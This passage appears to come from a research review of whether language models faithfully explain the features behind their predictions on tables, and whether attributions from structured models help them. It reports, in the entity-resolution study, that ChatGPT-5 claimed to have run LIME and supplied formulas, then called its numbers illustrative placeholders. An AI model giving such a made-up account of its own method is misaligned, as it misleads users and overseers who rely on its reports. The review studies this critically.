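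Their measure of reliance is also rough, because it records lost accuracy instead of changed answers. If deleting a feature corrects ten answers and makes ten others wrong, the feature scores zero. For GPT-4.1-mini on the income data, the scores of the 14 features had a standard deviation of only 0.01, so their order may be mostly noise. If so, one would expect a correlation near zero even from a model that described itself perfectly.

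Teofili and colleagues avoided that difficulty by removing the top-ranked features together. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. The models did this task, called entity resolution, on ten datasets and scored each field's contribution to their decisions. The researchers then removed increasing shares of the fields, from 10% to 90%, starting with the highest scores, and measured the area under the resulting F1 curve. A small area means that performance collapsed early, so the ranking had put the fields that mattered first. The models' own scores gave areas between 0.15 and 0.32, averaged over datasets, whereas scores computed by altering the records and querying the models again gave areas below 0.1.

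The researchers also asked the models how they had arrived at their scores. Claude consistently described comparing the two records field by field using a rule of thumb, without running a formal algorithm. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, a method that needs many queries on altered inputs, and supplied the formulas. In several replies, it then described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Llama gave different procedures for different records. None of the models had run the queries that LIME requires, so ChatGPT-5's account of how it produced its scores was itself unfaithful.

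The models' scores were still somewhat useful. When Teofili and colleagues used them to choose which fields to alter, they got explanations about as good as the fully computed ones with a fraction of the computation.

### Models that report their weights accurately

Other experiments give a better picture of self-description. Most of the studies above had to estimate the true influences from a model's ordinary behaviour, and the model could use common sense to give a convincing answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to use weights that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

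The models learned to choose accordingly. A logistic regression on their new choices recovered weights that correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, and these reports correlated with the recovered weights at 0.54 and 0.50. For the same models without fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out that the fine-tuned models were making an informed guess. Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights had not appeared in that training.

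Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to choose like Macbeth and, as a side effect, to describe Macbeth's tastes. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise argues that an accurate report could come from a stored fact about the model's preferences rather than from monitoring the decision. Such a report would still count as faithful under the definition used here.

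Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, separate the two possibilities. They call a report faithful if it is accurate and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of all sizes learned to make the choices well, but only the largest began to report its new weights accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their behaviour. In a closer study of the 32-billion-parameter model, its choices matched the intended weights before its reports became accurate. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

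The researchers then examined 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same character, but one reported accurately and the other did not. The researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the accurate models, both tasks depended most on components around layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reporting still depended most on components around that layer, but choosing depended most on those at layer 49. A plausible explanation is that the preferences were too late in the network for the parts that produce descriptions to use them. Consistent with this, Atkinson and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model reported its weights better when they trained only its first 10 to 20 layers.

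None of this gives much reason to trust the reports of the model in the kidney study. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested that model and seven other open models directly. The researchers interfered with each model's internal computation and asked it whether they had done so. All eight answered at chance level, although simple classifiers could detect the interference from the same activations. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers did not distinguish real from sham interference, but its stated confidence did to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.647. Reporting interference is a different task from ranking features, but the result shows that this model can contain information that its answers don't reflect.

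### Explanations that predict behaviour

The most favourable evidence on ordinary tables comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered and explained questions from seven datasets, among them heart disease and diabetes. For each question the researchers found a real case that differed in at most two features, and five other language models predicted the answer to it, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

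$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 0.30. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. An explanation might help just by stating common sense about heart disease, so Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that the models' own explanations contain something specific to those models. But between 5 and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, leaving all five predictors wrong, and the smallest models produced them at the highest rates.

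This result is compatible with the poor rankings in the other studies, because an explanation can be informative on average and still put features in the wrong order or omit one that mattered. The measure also works only if the model's answers vary. Zero-shot Qwen gave every kidney patient the same label, so a predictor could always guess right without reading any explanation, and the measure's denominator would be zero.

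*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests individual claims more directly. A second language model edits only one concept in a question, such as a patient's age. The researchers estimate how much such edits change the tested model's answers and count how often its explanations cite the concept as a factor. Faithful explanations should cite the most influential concepts most often.

### Influence in the kidney study

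Dasula and colleagues did not remove or alter any feature in a patient's record, so their data cannot show whether attributions changed which features influenced Qwen.

The gap between stated importance and actual influence matters most in the condition with examples, where attributions raised accuracy by seven points. The language model could have achieved that gain by giving more weight to the patient's own values or by following XGBoost's prediction.

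Deleting features from the record and the list separately could tell these apart. If deleting urea from the record changes Qwen's probability more when the list is present than when it is absent, the list has made Qwen rely more on the patient's urea. If the probability changes only when urea is deleted from the list, Qwen is responding to XGBoost's account of the patient. The list would have to omit urea's value, or "high urea" would remain in the prompt after urea was deleted from the record. Removing each of the 50 features in turn from the record takes 51 prompts per patient, including the one with the full record, or 15,300 for all 300 patients in one condition. That is far more than the 1,200 replies in the original experiment, but Qwen is small and each reply need only be a single digit with its probability.

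## Explanations attached to worked examples or used over repeated rounds

In the kidney study, XGBoost's attributions added 9 correct labels when the prompt held only the patient's record, and 21 when it also held four patients with known outcomes. Several other experiments combine explanations with known outcomes, and most of them report better output. In some, the worked examples include explanations but the new case does not. In others, a language model works over many rounds and gets feedback on each attempt. Perhaps an explanation helps when known outcomes show the model what the explanation implies. But these methods also change other things in the prompt, so the gains may have simpler causes.

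### AMPLIFY

An early method of this kind is AMPLIFY. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, tested it on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which were then among the strongest models. It deals with text questions instead of tables and has four steps:

1. Choose a proxy, a small language model that is cheap to explain. This was usually GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, after fine-tuning on the task.
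2. Choose the examples. Collect questions that the large model gets wrong, and rank them by the proxy's probability for its wrong answer minus its probability for the right one. If GPT-2 gives these answers 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.6. The questions with the highest scores go into the prompt.
3. Compute how strongly each word in an example pushes the proxy towards the right answer, and keep the top five words.
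4. Write the prompt. After each example question comes a sentence calling the five words "important clues" to the right answer, and then the answer itself.

The test question comes without keywords, so the large model cannot infer the proxy's verdict on it, whereas Qwen could infer XGBoost's verdict on a kidney patient. The large model has to produce its own keywords before it answers.

AMPLIFY raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy across seven tasks from 60.8% with ordinary examples to 72.7%. Examples with human-written reasoning reached 62.9%. The largest gain was on Causal Judgment, which tests reasoning about what caused an event, where accuracy rose from 57.8% to 76.3%. On Snarks, which tests recognising sarcasm, it rose from 75.0% to 91.6%. All the Snarks percentages are consistent with a 36-question test, so this would be a gain of about six questions. AMPLIFY helped less with school mathematics,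 where it reached 27.4%, compared with 22.7% for ordinary examples and 43.5% for examples with human-written reasoning.

Krishna and colleagues also varied how they chose the examples. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples, no keywords | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| Random choice, with keywords | 59.3 | 62.0 |
| Most faithful explanations, with keywords | 64.3 | 69.7 |
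| Lowest score in step 2, with keywords | 65.4 | 69.8 |
| Highest score in step 2, with keywords | 67.2 | 72.7 |

With randomly chosen examples, the keywords brought GPT-3.5 only 1.2 points above ordinary prompting, so nearly all of the 12-point gain depended on which examples went into the prompt. The lowest-scoring examples also beat the random ones by a wide margin, which is odd because a random draw from the same pool should score somewhere in between. Perhaps the random examples came from all the questions, not only those the large model had got wrong. If so, using questions the model had got wrong may have mattered more than the proxy's ranking.

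The experiment had no control prompt with the selected examples but without the keywords, so it is unclear whether the keywords contributed much or whether ten well-chosen examples would have done as well alone. Increasing the number of examples from five to ten raised GPT-3.5's average from 69.4% to 72.6%.

The proxy's own accuracy is another reason to doubt that its attributions passed on useful knowledge. The fine-tuned GPT-2 was right on 47.2% of the sarcasm questions, where guessing gives 50%, and on 26.9% of the questions about humorous changes to names, where guessing gives 25%. Yet GPT-3.5 improved on both tasks with keywords from this proxy. Tuning the proxy did help somewhat, as GPT-3.5 had a lower average, 65.4%, with an untuned GPT-2.

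### Self-AMPLIFY and the missing control

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) removed the proxy model in *Self-AMPLIFY*. They applied attribution methods directly to small open models and put the resulting keywords into the same model's prompt. In another version, the model saw the right answer to each example and explained it in three steps. They chose either examples the model had answered correctly or examples it had answered incorrectly, and reported the plain baseline separately for each choice. That baseline therefore seems to have used the same examples without explanations, which is the control that AMPLIFY lacked.

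The following table averages their accuracies over five datasets and both ways of choosing examples:

| Model | Examples only | Keywords from a BERT proxy | Keywords from the model itself | Explanations written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 65.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | 50.8 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 52.9 | 53.8 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 40.6 | 40.2 | 39.1 | 41.6 |

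In the three larger models, adding keywords from the model itself to the same examples raised scores by four to eight points. Hard examples alone do not explain this gain. Without explanations, the three models averaged 51.6% with examples they had got wrong and 53.2% with examples they had got right. With these keywords, the averages were 58.6% and 58.5%. This weakens the idea that a model benefits mainly from seeing its own mistakes, although Bhan and colleagues did not rank the mistakes as AMPLIFY does.

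They also tested random keywords in ten runs with Mistral-7B. Random words averaged 54.6%, while words chosen by three real methods averaged 57.5% to 57.7%. The real keywords did better in nearly every comparison, so their content added about three percentage points. Any further gain over plain examples would have to come from the format, which makes the model name some clues before it answers.

The BERT proxy correctly answered only 20.9% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, which is about the rate expected from guessing. Its keywords nevertheless raised Zephyr's accuracy on those questions from 53.3% to 61.3% with one set of examples and from 56.3% to 68.0% with the other. Mistral's accuracy rose by three points with one set and did not improve with the other.

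These results are encouraging but indirect evidence for shallow adoption. Explanations in worked examples can change a 7-billion-parameter model's answers, and part of the change depends on their content. But the experiments used no structured model, and the language models received no reasons for the case they had to decide.

### RashomonLLM

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, goes further and has a language model write, use and revise an explanation of a whole table. The explanation is the language model's own, not a set of attributions from a structured model. The method, called RashomonLLM, alternates between three prompts:

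- The explanation prompt supplies labelled records and requests a short list of conditional rules for predicting the outcome.
- The prediction prompt supplies the rules with new records and requires the model to base its analysis strictly on them.
- The reflection prompt supplies cases that the rules got wrong, with their true labels, and requests a rewrite that corrects the errors and keeps the rules that already work.

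The cycle repeats until the error on a validation set stops falling. Li starts the cycle from many differently worded prompts and hides a random fifth of the features in each round, so that the runs find different rules. A final step keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the resulting explanations.

One test used records from Kuaishou, a Chinese live-streaming platform, to predict whether a user would click on a stream. The initial rules predicted a click for users who often clicked and owned an expensive phone, and were right for 66.8% of 1,000 held-out records. Given the errors, the model dropped the phone requirement, and accuracy rose to 74.7%. Two more revisions, which mainly adjusted the thresholds, brought accuracy to 77.1%.

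Li also tested the method with parts removed, on this task and two others. One was predicting whether bank customers would leave, and the other was predicting how many months patients would survive after a transplant without a relapse or similar event. Li used the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B for the click task and GPT-4o for the other two.

| Version | Clicks (accuracy) | Bank customers (accuracy) | Survival (error in months) |
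|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.650 | 0.903 | 21.3 |
| One round | 0.689 | 0.736 | 38.4 |
| Repeated rounds, placebo explanation | 0.711 | – | – |
| Repeated rounds, fixed explanation prompt | 0.751 | 0.838 | 26.4 |
| Full method | 0.771 | 0.921 | 19.8 |

The placebo was a randomly drawn, irrelevant explanation of the same length as the real one. It beat prediction alone by 6 points on the click task, so half of the full method's 12-point gain did not require a relevant explanation. A fixed explanation prompt reached 0.751 on this task, and revising the prompt in response to errors added 2 points.

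On the other two tasks, an explanation could make predictions much worse. After a single round, accuracy on bank customers was 17 points lower than with no explanation, and the error in survival time was almost twice as large. Even repeated rounds with a fixed prompt did worse than prediction alone. Only the full method, which used errors to revise the explanation prompt, did better. This is almost the opposite of shallow adoption, because GPT-4o seems to have followed bad rules, as the prompt required, when it would have predicted better from its own reading of the records.

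The sizes of these effects warrant some caution. GPT-4o without an explanation was as accurate on the bank data as the winning entry in a public competition (0.903 versus 0.902), which is hard to reconcile with the poor results of prompting in most other studies of tables. Li does not explain why the fixed prompt helped so much with clicks and hurt elsewhere.

The model's size mattered little. On the click task, Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.767 with the full method, while a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters reached 0.773. So a model about as small as the one in the kidney study can use an explanation well under the right conditions.

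In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Li supplied explanations from outside. GPT-4o had to predict credit scores generated from a simple four-feature formula that, for example, took off 15 points for each credit inquiry. The typical error was 5.97 points without an explanation and 0.81 with the true one. When Li distorted the feature importances by 1, 5 and 10%, the error rose to 0.98, 1.84 and 3.36. The error grew with the distortion, as one would expect if the model was using the explanation. The task was unusually favourable, because a correct description of a linear formula is almost a set of instructions for calculating the answer.

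### A SHAP report in a search for better features

*Explanation-Guided Evolution of LLM-driven Feature Engineering* (Luo, Bäck and van Stein, 2026) used real SHAP values from a structured model, but its language model produces a different kind of output, short programs that add new columns to a table. One such column is the product of cholesterol and maximum heart rate. XGBoost then trains on the enlarged table, and its cross-validated accuracy is the program's score.

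The search keeps the five best programs and asks the language model to revise each one, up to a total of 200 evaluations. Each request contains the old program, its score and a SHAP report on its new columns. The report marks a column KEEP if it has at least 5% of the total attribution, REPLACE if it has less than 1%, and REFINE otherwise. It also suggests pairs of columns to combine and flags near-copies of existing columns.

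In one revision for a heart disease dataset, Claude Haiku 5.5 received a program with ten new columns. It left the four columns marked KEEP unchanged, removed the three marked REPLACE and retained the three marked REFINE. It also added two products the report had suggested. Accuracy rose from 0.866 to 0.873.

Luo and colleagues compared their method with LLM-FE, an earlier search that shows the language model only programs and scores. Because the two also search in different ways, they added a control that ran their own search without the SHAP report. This is how many programs each needed before its average score over 22 datasets reached LLM-FE's final level:

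| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-FE | 200 | 200 |
| New search without the SHAP report | 97 | 131 |
| New search with the SHAP report | 53 | 61 |

For DeepSeek, the new search alone reduced the number of programs needed by 103, and adding the report reduced it by another 44. For Haiku, the reductions were 69 and 70. In both cases, the report roughly halved the number of programs the new search needed. With GPT-3.5, LLM-FE was faster than the new search with or without the report, and the report made no difference.

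The reason is visible in the programs. The next table gives the percentage of columns that the language model recreated in its revision. For the control, the researchers calculated the labels afterwards, so the model never saw them.

| Model | KEEP | REFINE | REPLACE | KEEP, label hidden | REPLACE, label hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96 | 74 | 32 | 82 | 79 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 68 | 45 | 3.5 | 81 | 79 |
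| GPT-3.5 | 39 | 35 | 36 | 48 | 53 |

DeepSeek and Haiku kept useful and useless columns at almost the same rate without the report, but discarded most of the useless ones when they had it. This is clear evidence that supplied attributions can change what a language model does, because it comes from the programs and not from the model's account of them. GPT-3.5 received the same kind of report and ignored the labels. This resembles shallow adoption because the attributions hardly affected its output, but nobody asked it to state its reasons.

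The report sped up the search, but programs found with it scored about the same on new data as the others. Compared with the control, the report raised the score by more than 0.01 on four datasets with DeepSeek and five with Haiku, and lowered it by more than 0.01 on two datasets with each. Scores on new data levelled off within the first 25 programs, so these datasets left little room for improvement.

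In the kidney study, Qwen had to work out how a list of contributions bears on a diagnosis. DeepSeek and Haiku received a report in which software had already turned the SHAP values into instructions. The experiment shows that they follow those instructions, but not whether they could have drawn the same conclusions from the numbers alone.

### Teaching a rule with explained examples

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) comes closest to directly testing explained examples. It examines whether language models could stand in for people in studies of explanations. One of the human studies it adapted had taught people to judge blood alcohol levels. People who saw only examples were right on 59.0% of new cases, compared with 61.4% for those who also received causal explanations and 63.6% for those who received counterfactuals, which are changed versions of examples that have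 the opposite outcome.

Language models may already know the formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues invented a rule with five unnamed features. The label is 1 if a weighted score reaches 4.71. Fourteen models answered 300 questions under each of three conditions, with the same five labelled examples every time:

- The control condition contained only the examples.
- The causal condition added a sentence to each example, stating that part of the reason for its label was that a certain feature had a certain value.
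- The counterfactual condition added a changed version of each example with the opposite label.

For instance, the case (0, 0, 2.25, 1.71, 1.09) has the label 0. Changing the second feature to 1 also alters the two features that depend on it, which gives (0, 1, 2.25, 4.65, 1.20) with the label 1. The questions themselves came without explanations. (The main text mentions importance scores in the causal condition, but the detailed description in the appendix rules them out.)

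The main result is a rank correlation between each model's order of the three conditions and the human order. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human order exactly, for a correlation of 1. Five scored 0.5, and Gemma 3 27B scored −0.5. With three conditions, a correlation of 0.5 means that one neighbouring pair has swapped places, which leaves counterfactuals ahead of the control, and −0.5 means that the control is ahead. So 13 of the 14 models did better with counterfactual pairs than with the examples alone, and for 11 of them this held in at least 95% of resamples of the questions. At least eight did better with the causal sentence than without it.

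The rank correlations do not show how large the gains were. The causal sentence is a fairer test of an explanation than the counterfactual pair, because it adds no new cases. Each counterfactual pair adds a labelled case that helps locate the boundary between the two labels, so models in the counterfactual condition were given ten outcomes, compared with five in the other two conditions. A control with ten ordinary examples would show whether the pairing itself matters. In a separate experiment on reliance, Kenny and colleagues attached explanations to the case that the model had to decide.

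### Whether the outcomes make the difference

All these experiments provide known outcomes along with the explanations: labels in AMPLIFY and the teaching experiment, corrected errors in RashomonLLM, and scores in the feature search. That fits the kidney result, where attributions achieved half of their possible gain with examples and less than a tenth without them. But no study rules out every simpler account of its results, and the table shows which ones each study's controls exclude.

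| Study | Extra text | Extra examples | Choice of hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMPLIFY | Open | Open | Open |
| Self-AMPLIFY | Excluded for about 3 points by random keywords | Excluded by plain examples | Excluded by plain examples |
| RashomonLLM, clicks | Excluded for 6 points by the placebo | Partly open | Partly open |
| SHAP report | Mostly excluded by the hidden labels | Excluded by the control without a report | Excluded by the control without a report |
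| Teaching, causal sentence | Open | Excluded by the control | Excluded by the control |
| Teaching, counterfactual pairs | Open | Open | Open |
| Kidney study | Open | Excluded by the few-shot condition | Excluded by the few-shot condition |

The hidden labels do not rule out every effect of extra text, but extra text alone is very unlikely to make a model discard the right columns. In RashomonLLM, two entries are only partly open because the explanation summarizes labelled records and is rewritten in response to errors. Replacing the explanation with a placebo may remove information about outcomes along with the reasons.

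Together, the controls make it fairly safe to say that the content of an explanation can improve a language model's output when outcomes are also available. They don't show that outcomes are necessary, because only the kidney study compares the same explanation with and without them, and its result could have another cause. The examples may have merely weakened Qwen's default of "no injury", so that the attributions changed its predictions for patients already near the boundary, without Qwen learning anything about what the attributions implied.

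The four kidney examples may also have lacked attributions. If so, they could show Qwen how records relate to outcomes but not how XGBoost's lists relate to outcomes, and the kidney study would be less similar to AMPLIFY than it appears.

The credit-score and feature-search experiments suggest a broader version of the hypothesis. A correct formula gives the steps for calculating a score, and the word REPLACE specifies what to do with a column, so these explanations largely make clear how to use them. XGBoost's list of five contributions lacks a step needed to reach a prediction, because it omits the base value and the total at which the prediction becomes "injury". On this view, labelled examples are one way to supply the missing step, and an explicit rule or fine-tuning on explanations would be others.

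A simple test would add one sentence to the kidney attributions given to Qwen, stating that XGBoost predicts injury when the base value and all the contributions sum to more than zero, and giving that sum. If the labels changed as much as they did with four examples, the rule would have been enough without the outcomes. Because the added sentence also reveals XGBoost's prediction, the test would need a second prompt that gives only the prediction. Another test would compare a prompt that pairs the four examples with their own attributions against one that pairs them with other patients' attributions, keeping the new patient's list the same. If Qwen learns from the outcomes what a list implies, the mismatched lists should remove much of the gain.

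## Explanations attached to the case being decided

Most of the experiments with worked examples gave no explanation for the new case, but Qwen received XGBoost's reasons for the patient it was assessing. Other researchers have also put a structured model's output for the current case into a language model's prompt, usually including an explicit prediction. The language model can then use the reasons, adopt the prediction or ignore both.

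### Judging a forecast of electricity use

Lukassen and colleagues trained XGBoost to forecast the weekly electricity use of one household near Paris. The features were the household's use in each of the previous seven weeks, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 test weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each turned the forecast and its SHAP values into a plain-language explanation of at most six bullet points. The same two models then made 2,730 judgments across five experiments.

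The judges assessed XGBoost's forecasts and did not make their own. In the first experiment, they had to state whether a forecast was off by less than 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30%, or more. A judge that ignored the explanation would not show shallow adoption, because it had no prediction of its own to change.

Every prompt contained the features and the forecast. Some also contained the SHAP values, statistics about XGBoost's typical error, or the written explanation.

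| Added to the prompt | Judgments | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| SHAP values | 120 | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| Error statistics | 120 | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| SHAP values and error statistics | 120 | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| SHAP values, error statistics and explanation | 240 | 39.2% | 3.92 |

SHAP values alone added three correct judgments out of 120, and the explanation added none. No difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the explanation's effect on the odds of a correct judgment (0.47 to 1.48 times) includes both a moderate loss and a moderate gain.

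The judges did poorly in every condition. The error was between 5 and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right 48.3% of the time. The prompt discouraged this by telling the judges not to default to a safe middle answer. Of the 720 replies, 95 had no readable confidence rating, and all of these counted as wrong. They were somewhat more common when the prompt included an explanation. Without them, accuracy in the last two rows of the table is 46.7% and 46.5%, so the apparent loss from adding an explanation disappears.

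One test week in November 2009 shows why SHAP values could hardly help with this task. XGBoost's average output was 177.4 kilowatt-hours. The time of year added 24.0, the household's use six weeks earlier subtracted 13.5, and its use in the previous week subtracted 11.8. With the smaller contributions, the forecast came to 175.4. The household used 208.2, so the forecast was 15.7% too low. The SHAP values account for the forecast exactly but contain no information about the true figure. A kidney patient's attributions, in contrast, reveal much about XGBoost's prediction, which was usually right. The lack of improvement on the electricity task is therefore weak evidence about whether language models can use attributions to make better predictions.

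SHAP values are more relevant to another of the five tasks. Lukassen and colleagues changed the three most influential features of each week, and the judges had to predict whether XGBoost's forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5%. They were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% when they also had an explanation. This difference was not significant either, but the judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy when they had explanations. Their accuracy then rose from 24% at a confidence of 3 to 71% at a confidence of 5, compared with a rise from 41% to 56% without explanations.

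In another task, the judges saw explanations only for five earlier weeks whose errors they knew, as in the previous section's experiments. Accuracy was 36.4% without explanations and 40.5% with them. The whole gain came from DeepSeek-R1, and the uncertainty was large. Average confidence was 3.57 in both conditions.

### Explanations of the wrong week

If an explanation raises confidence without improving accuracy, the mere presence of extra text might be responsible. To test this, Lukassen and colleagues repeated the first task with placebo explanations, each written for a different week. All the prompts included SHAP values and error statistics.

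| Explanation | Accuracy | Mean confidence | DeepSeek-R1's confidence | GPT-4o's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.00 |
| For this week | 47.9% | 3.95 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| For another week | 45.8% | 3.90 | 3.71 | 4.09 |

The placebo described a different forecast and different contributions from those elsewhere in the prompt, so a judge that relied on it should have made more mistakes. Accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the explanations had little influence on the judges' answers.

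Real explanations raised average confidence by 0.14 points and placebos by 0.09, and the difference was not significant. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence depends on the presence of text, not its content. The separate figures for the two judges make this less certain. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 with the real explanation and by 0.09 with the placebo, so the content seems to have had an effect. GPT-4o's confidence rose only with the placebo. Averaging the judges makes the effects of real and placebo explanations look more similar than they were for either one. All these changes are small on a five-point scale.

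This experiment also repeated two conditions from the first one, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Judges given SHAP values, error statistics and a real explanation were right 39.2% of the time in the first experiment and 47.9% in the second. That gap is larger than any difference between conditions within either experiment. Most of it comes from unreadable replies in the first experiment, since the second had none.

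### Corrupted inputs and false reassurance

The one significant effect on accuracy came from an experiment with corrupted data. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the household's past electricity use with values that made no sense for the season. The previous week's use, for example, became about 51 kilowatt-hours in cold weeks, less than a third of the average, and about 328 in warm weeks. XGBoost made new forecasts from these inputs, and the language models explained them as before. The judges then had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

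These are the numbers of forecasts that they called unreliable:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week, no explanation | 6 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 5.0% |
| Normal week, explanation | 4 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 1.7% |
| Corrupted week, no explanation | 33 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 30.0% |
| Corrupted week, explanation | 35 of 120 | 1 of 120 | 15.0% |

Explanations reduced the detection rate for corrupted inputs from 30% to 15%. Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance and suggest that fluent explanations of the attributions made strange inputs look sensible. GPT-4o hardly ever objected to a forecast, so nearly all of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1.

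DeepSeek-R1 also objected to fewer normal forecasts when it had an explanation. Its odds of objecting were 11 times higher for a corrupted week than for a normal week without an explanation, and 12 times higher with one. These ratios are rough, because they depend on only ten objections to normal weeks, but they suggest that DeepSeek-R1 remained about as good at telling the two kinds of week apart. The explanations seem to have made it less willing to object to any forecast, which is as harmful to someone who depends on the warnings as a loss of ability would be. The same distinction between a changed threshold and a changed ability applied to Qwen's default of "no injury".

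The reassurance may not have come from the attributions. The prompt for writing explanations included a question about how much confidence the reader could place in the forecast. In the example that Lukassen and colleagues print, GPT-4o wrote that the reader can "reasonably trust the prediction", although that forecast was 15.7% too low. If the explanations of corrupted weeks contained similar advice, DeepSeek-R1 may have relied on it. Testing the explanations without that advice would show how much of the effect the account of the SHAP values produced on its own.

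### Predicting income with a classifier's advice

In Kenny and colleagues' reliance experiment, language models did make their own predictions. They decided from nine census features, such as age, education and working hours, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The advice came from a random forest, a structured model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers chose cases on which the forest was often wrong, and it was right on 260 of 416 (62.5%).

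The same 14 models as in the teaching experiment judged every case under three conditions. All the prompts contained the same five labelled examples.

- The control condition had no advice.
- The LIME condition added the forest's prediction and a list of feature contributions. LIME is an attribution method that alters a case many times and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.
- The neighbour condition added the forest's prediction and the two most similar people in its training data, with their true incomes and the forest's predictions for them.

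In the human study behind this experiment, people did best with neighbours, second best without advice and worst with LIME. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Small 3.2 matched this order exactly, for a rank correlation of 1. Qwen3.5 122B had a correlation of 0.87, which means a tie between two conditions. The other nine models, including GPT-5.5, had a correlation of 0.5. (One passage in the appendix implies that these results also include a second task, but the main text treats the income task as the primary result, and the values are ones that three conditions of a single task can produce.)

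As before, a correlation of 0.5 means that two adjacent places were swapped, so the control ranked either first or last. Neighbours rank ahead of LIME in both cases, and also in the tie, so all 14 models were more accurate with neighbours than with LIME. This comparison is more informative than one with the control because both prompts contained the same prediction from the forest. Unless the difference was due to chance, something in the neighbours themselves must have caused it.

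There are two likely reasons. The neighbours were two more people with known incomes, so they partly served as extra worked examples. They also showed whether the forest had been right about similar people. LIME contributions describe how the forest reached its prediction, but not whether that kind of prediction tends to be right. If the second reason matters more, a language model might benefit more from a structured model's track record on similar patients than from its attributions.

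As Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with the control can't separate the effect of the forest's prediction from the effect of LIME's explanation. At least four models did worse with LIME than without any help. A model that always followed the forest would be right 62.5% of the time, so following it would lower the accuracy of any model that could do better alone. LIME's contributions may have made models more likely to follow the forest, made them less likely to, or had no effect. Testing this would require a condition with only the forest's prediction. A condition with only the contributions would not be enough, since they leak the prediction.

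The order of the conditions is also uncertain for many models. When the researchers resampled the cases, the 95% intervals for six of the 14 correlations extended below zero. Even a perfect match with the human order could depend on a handful of the 416 cases. In the second task, inferring a person's profession from a short biography, the models did so well alone that advice could add little.

The instructions may have affected the results too. Kenny and colleagues told each model to pretend to be a participant in a study of how people rely on AI. Lukassen and colleagues told their judge models that they had a limited background in machine learning and statistics. Both teams wanted language models to stand in for human readers. A hospital would want the model's best prediction, and the same model might handle a structured model's output differently if told to give one.

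### Risk scores and attributions in a hospital prompt

An older system came closer to hospital use. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ColaCare*, predicted deaths in hospital and readmissions within 30 days, partly from the same MIMIC-IV database as the kidney study. The system works in four steps:

1. Three neural networks trained on hospital records each estimate the patient's risk, and software computes SHAP values for each estimate.
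2. For each network, a language model receives the risk score, the SHAP values, basic facts about the patient and passages from a medical manual. It then writes a review of the case.
3. Another copy of the language model combines the three reviews into a report. The reviewers agree or object, and the report goes through up to three rounds of discussion.
4. A small trained network, called the fusion network, computes the final risk from the report and from the three neural networks' internal representations of the patient.

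Wang and colleagues also tested versions with parts missing. The table shows results for predicting deaths among 968 test patients, 115 of whom died. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precise the warnings are as a model catches more of the deaths. Random guessing would score about 0.12.

| Version | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Language models with raw records | 0.744 | 0.277 |
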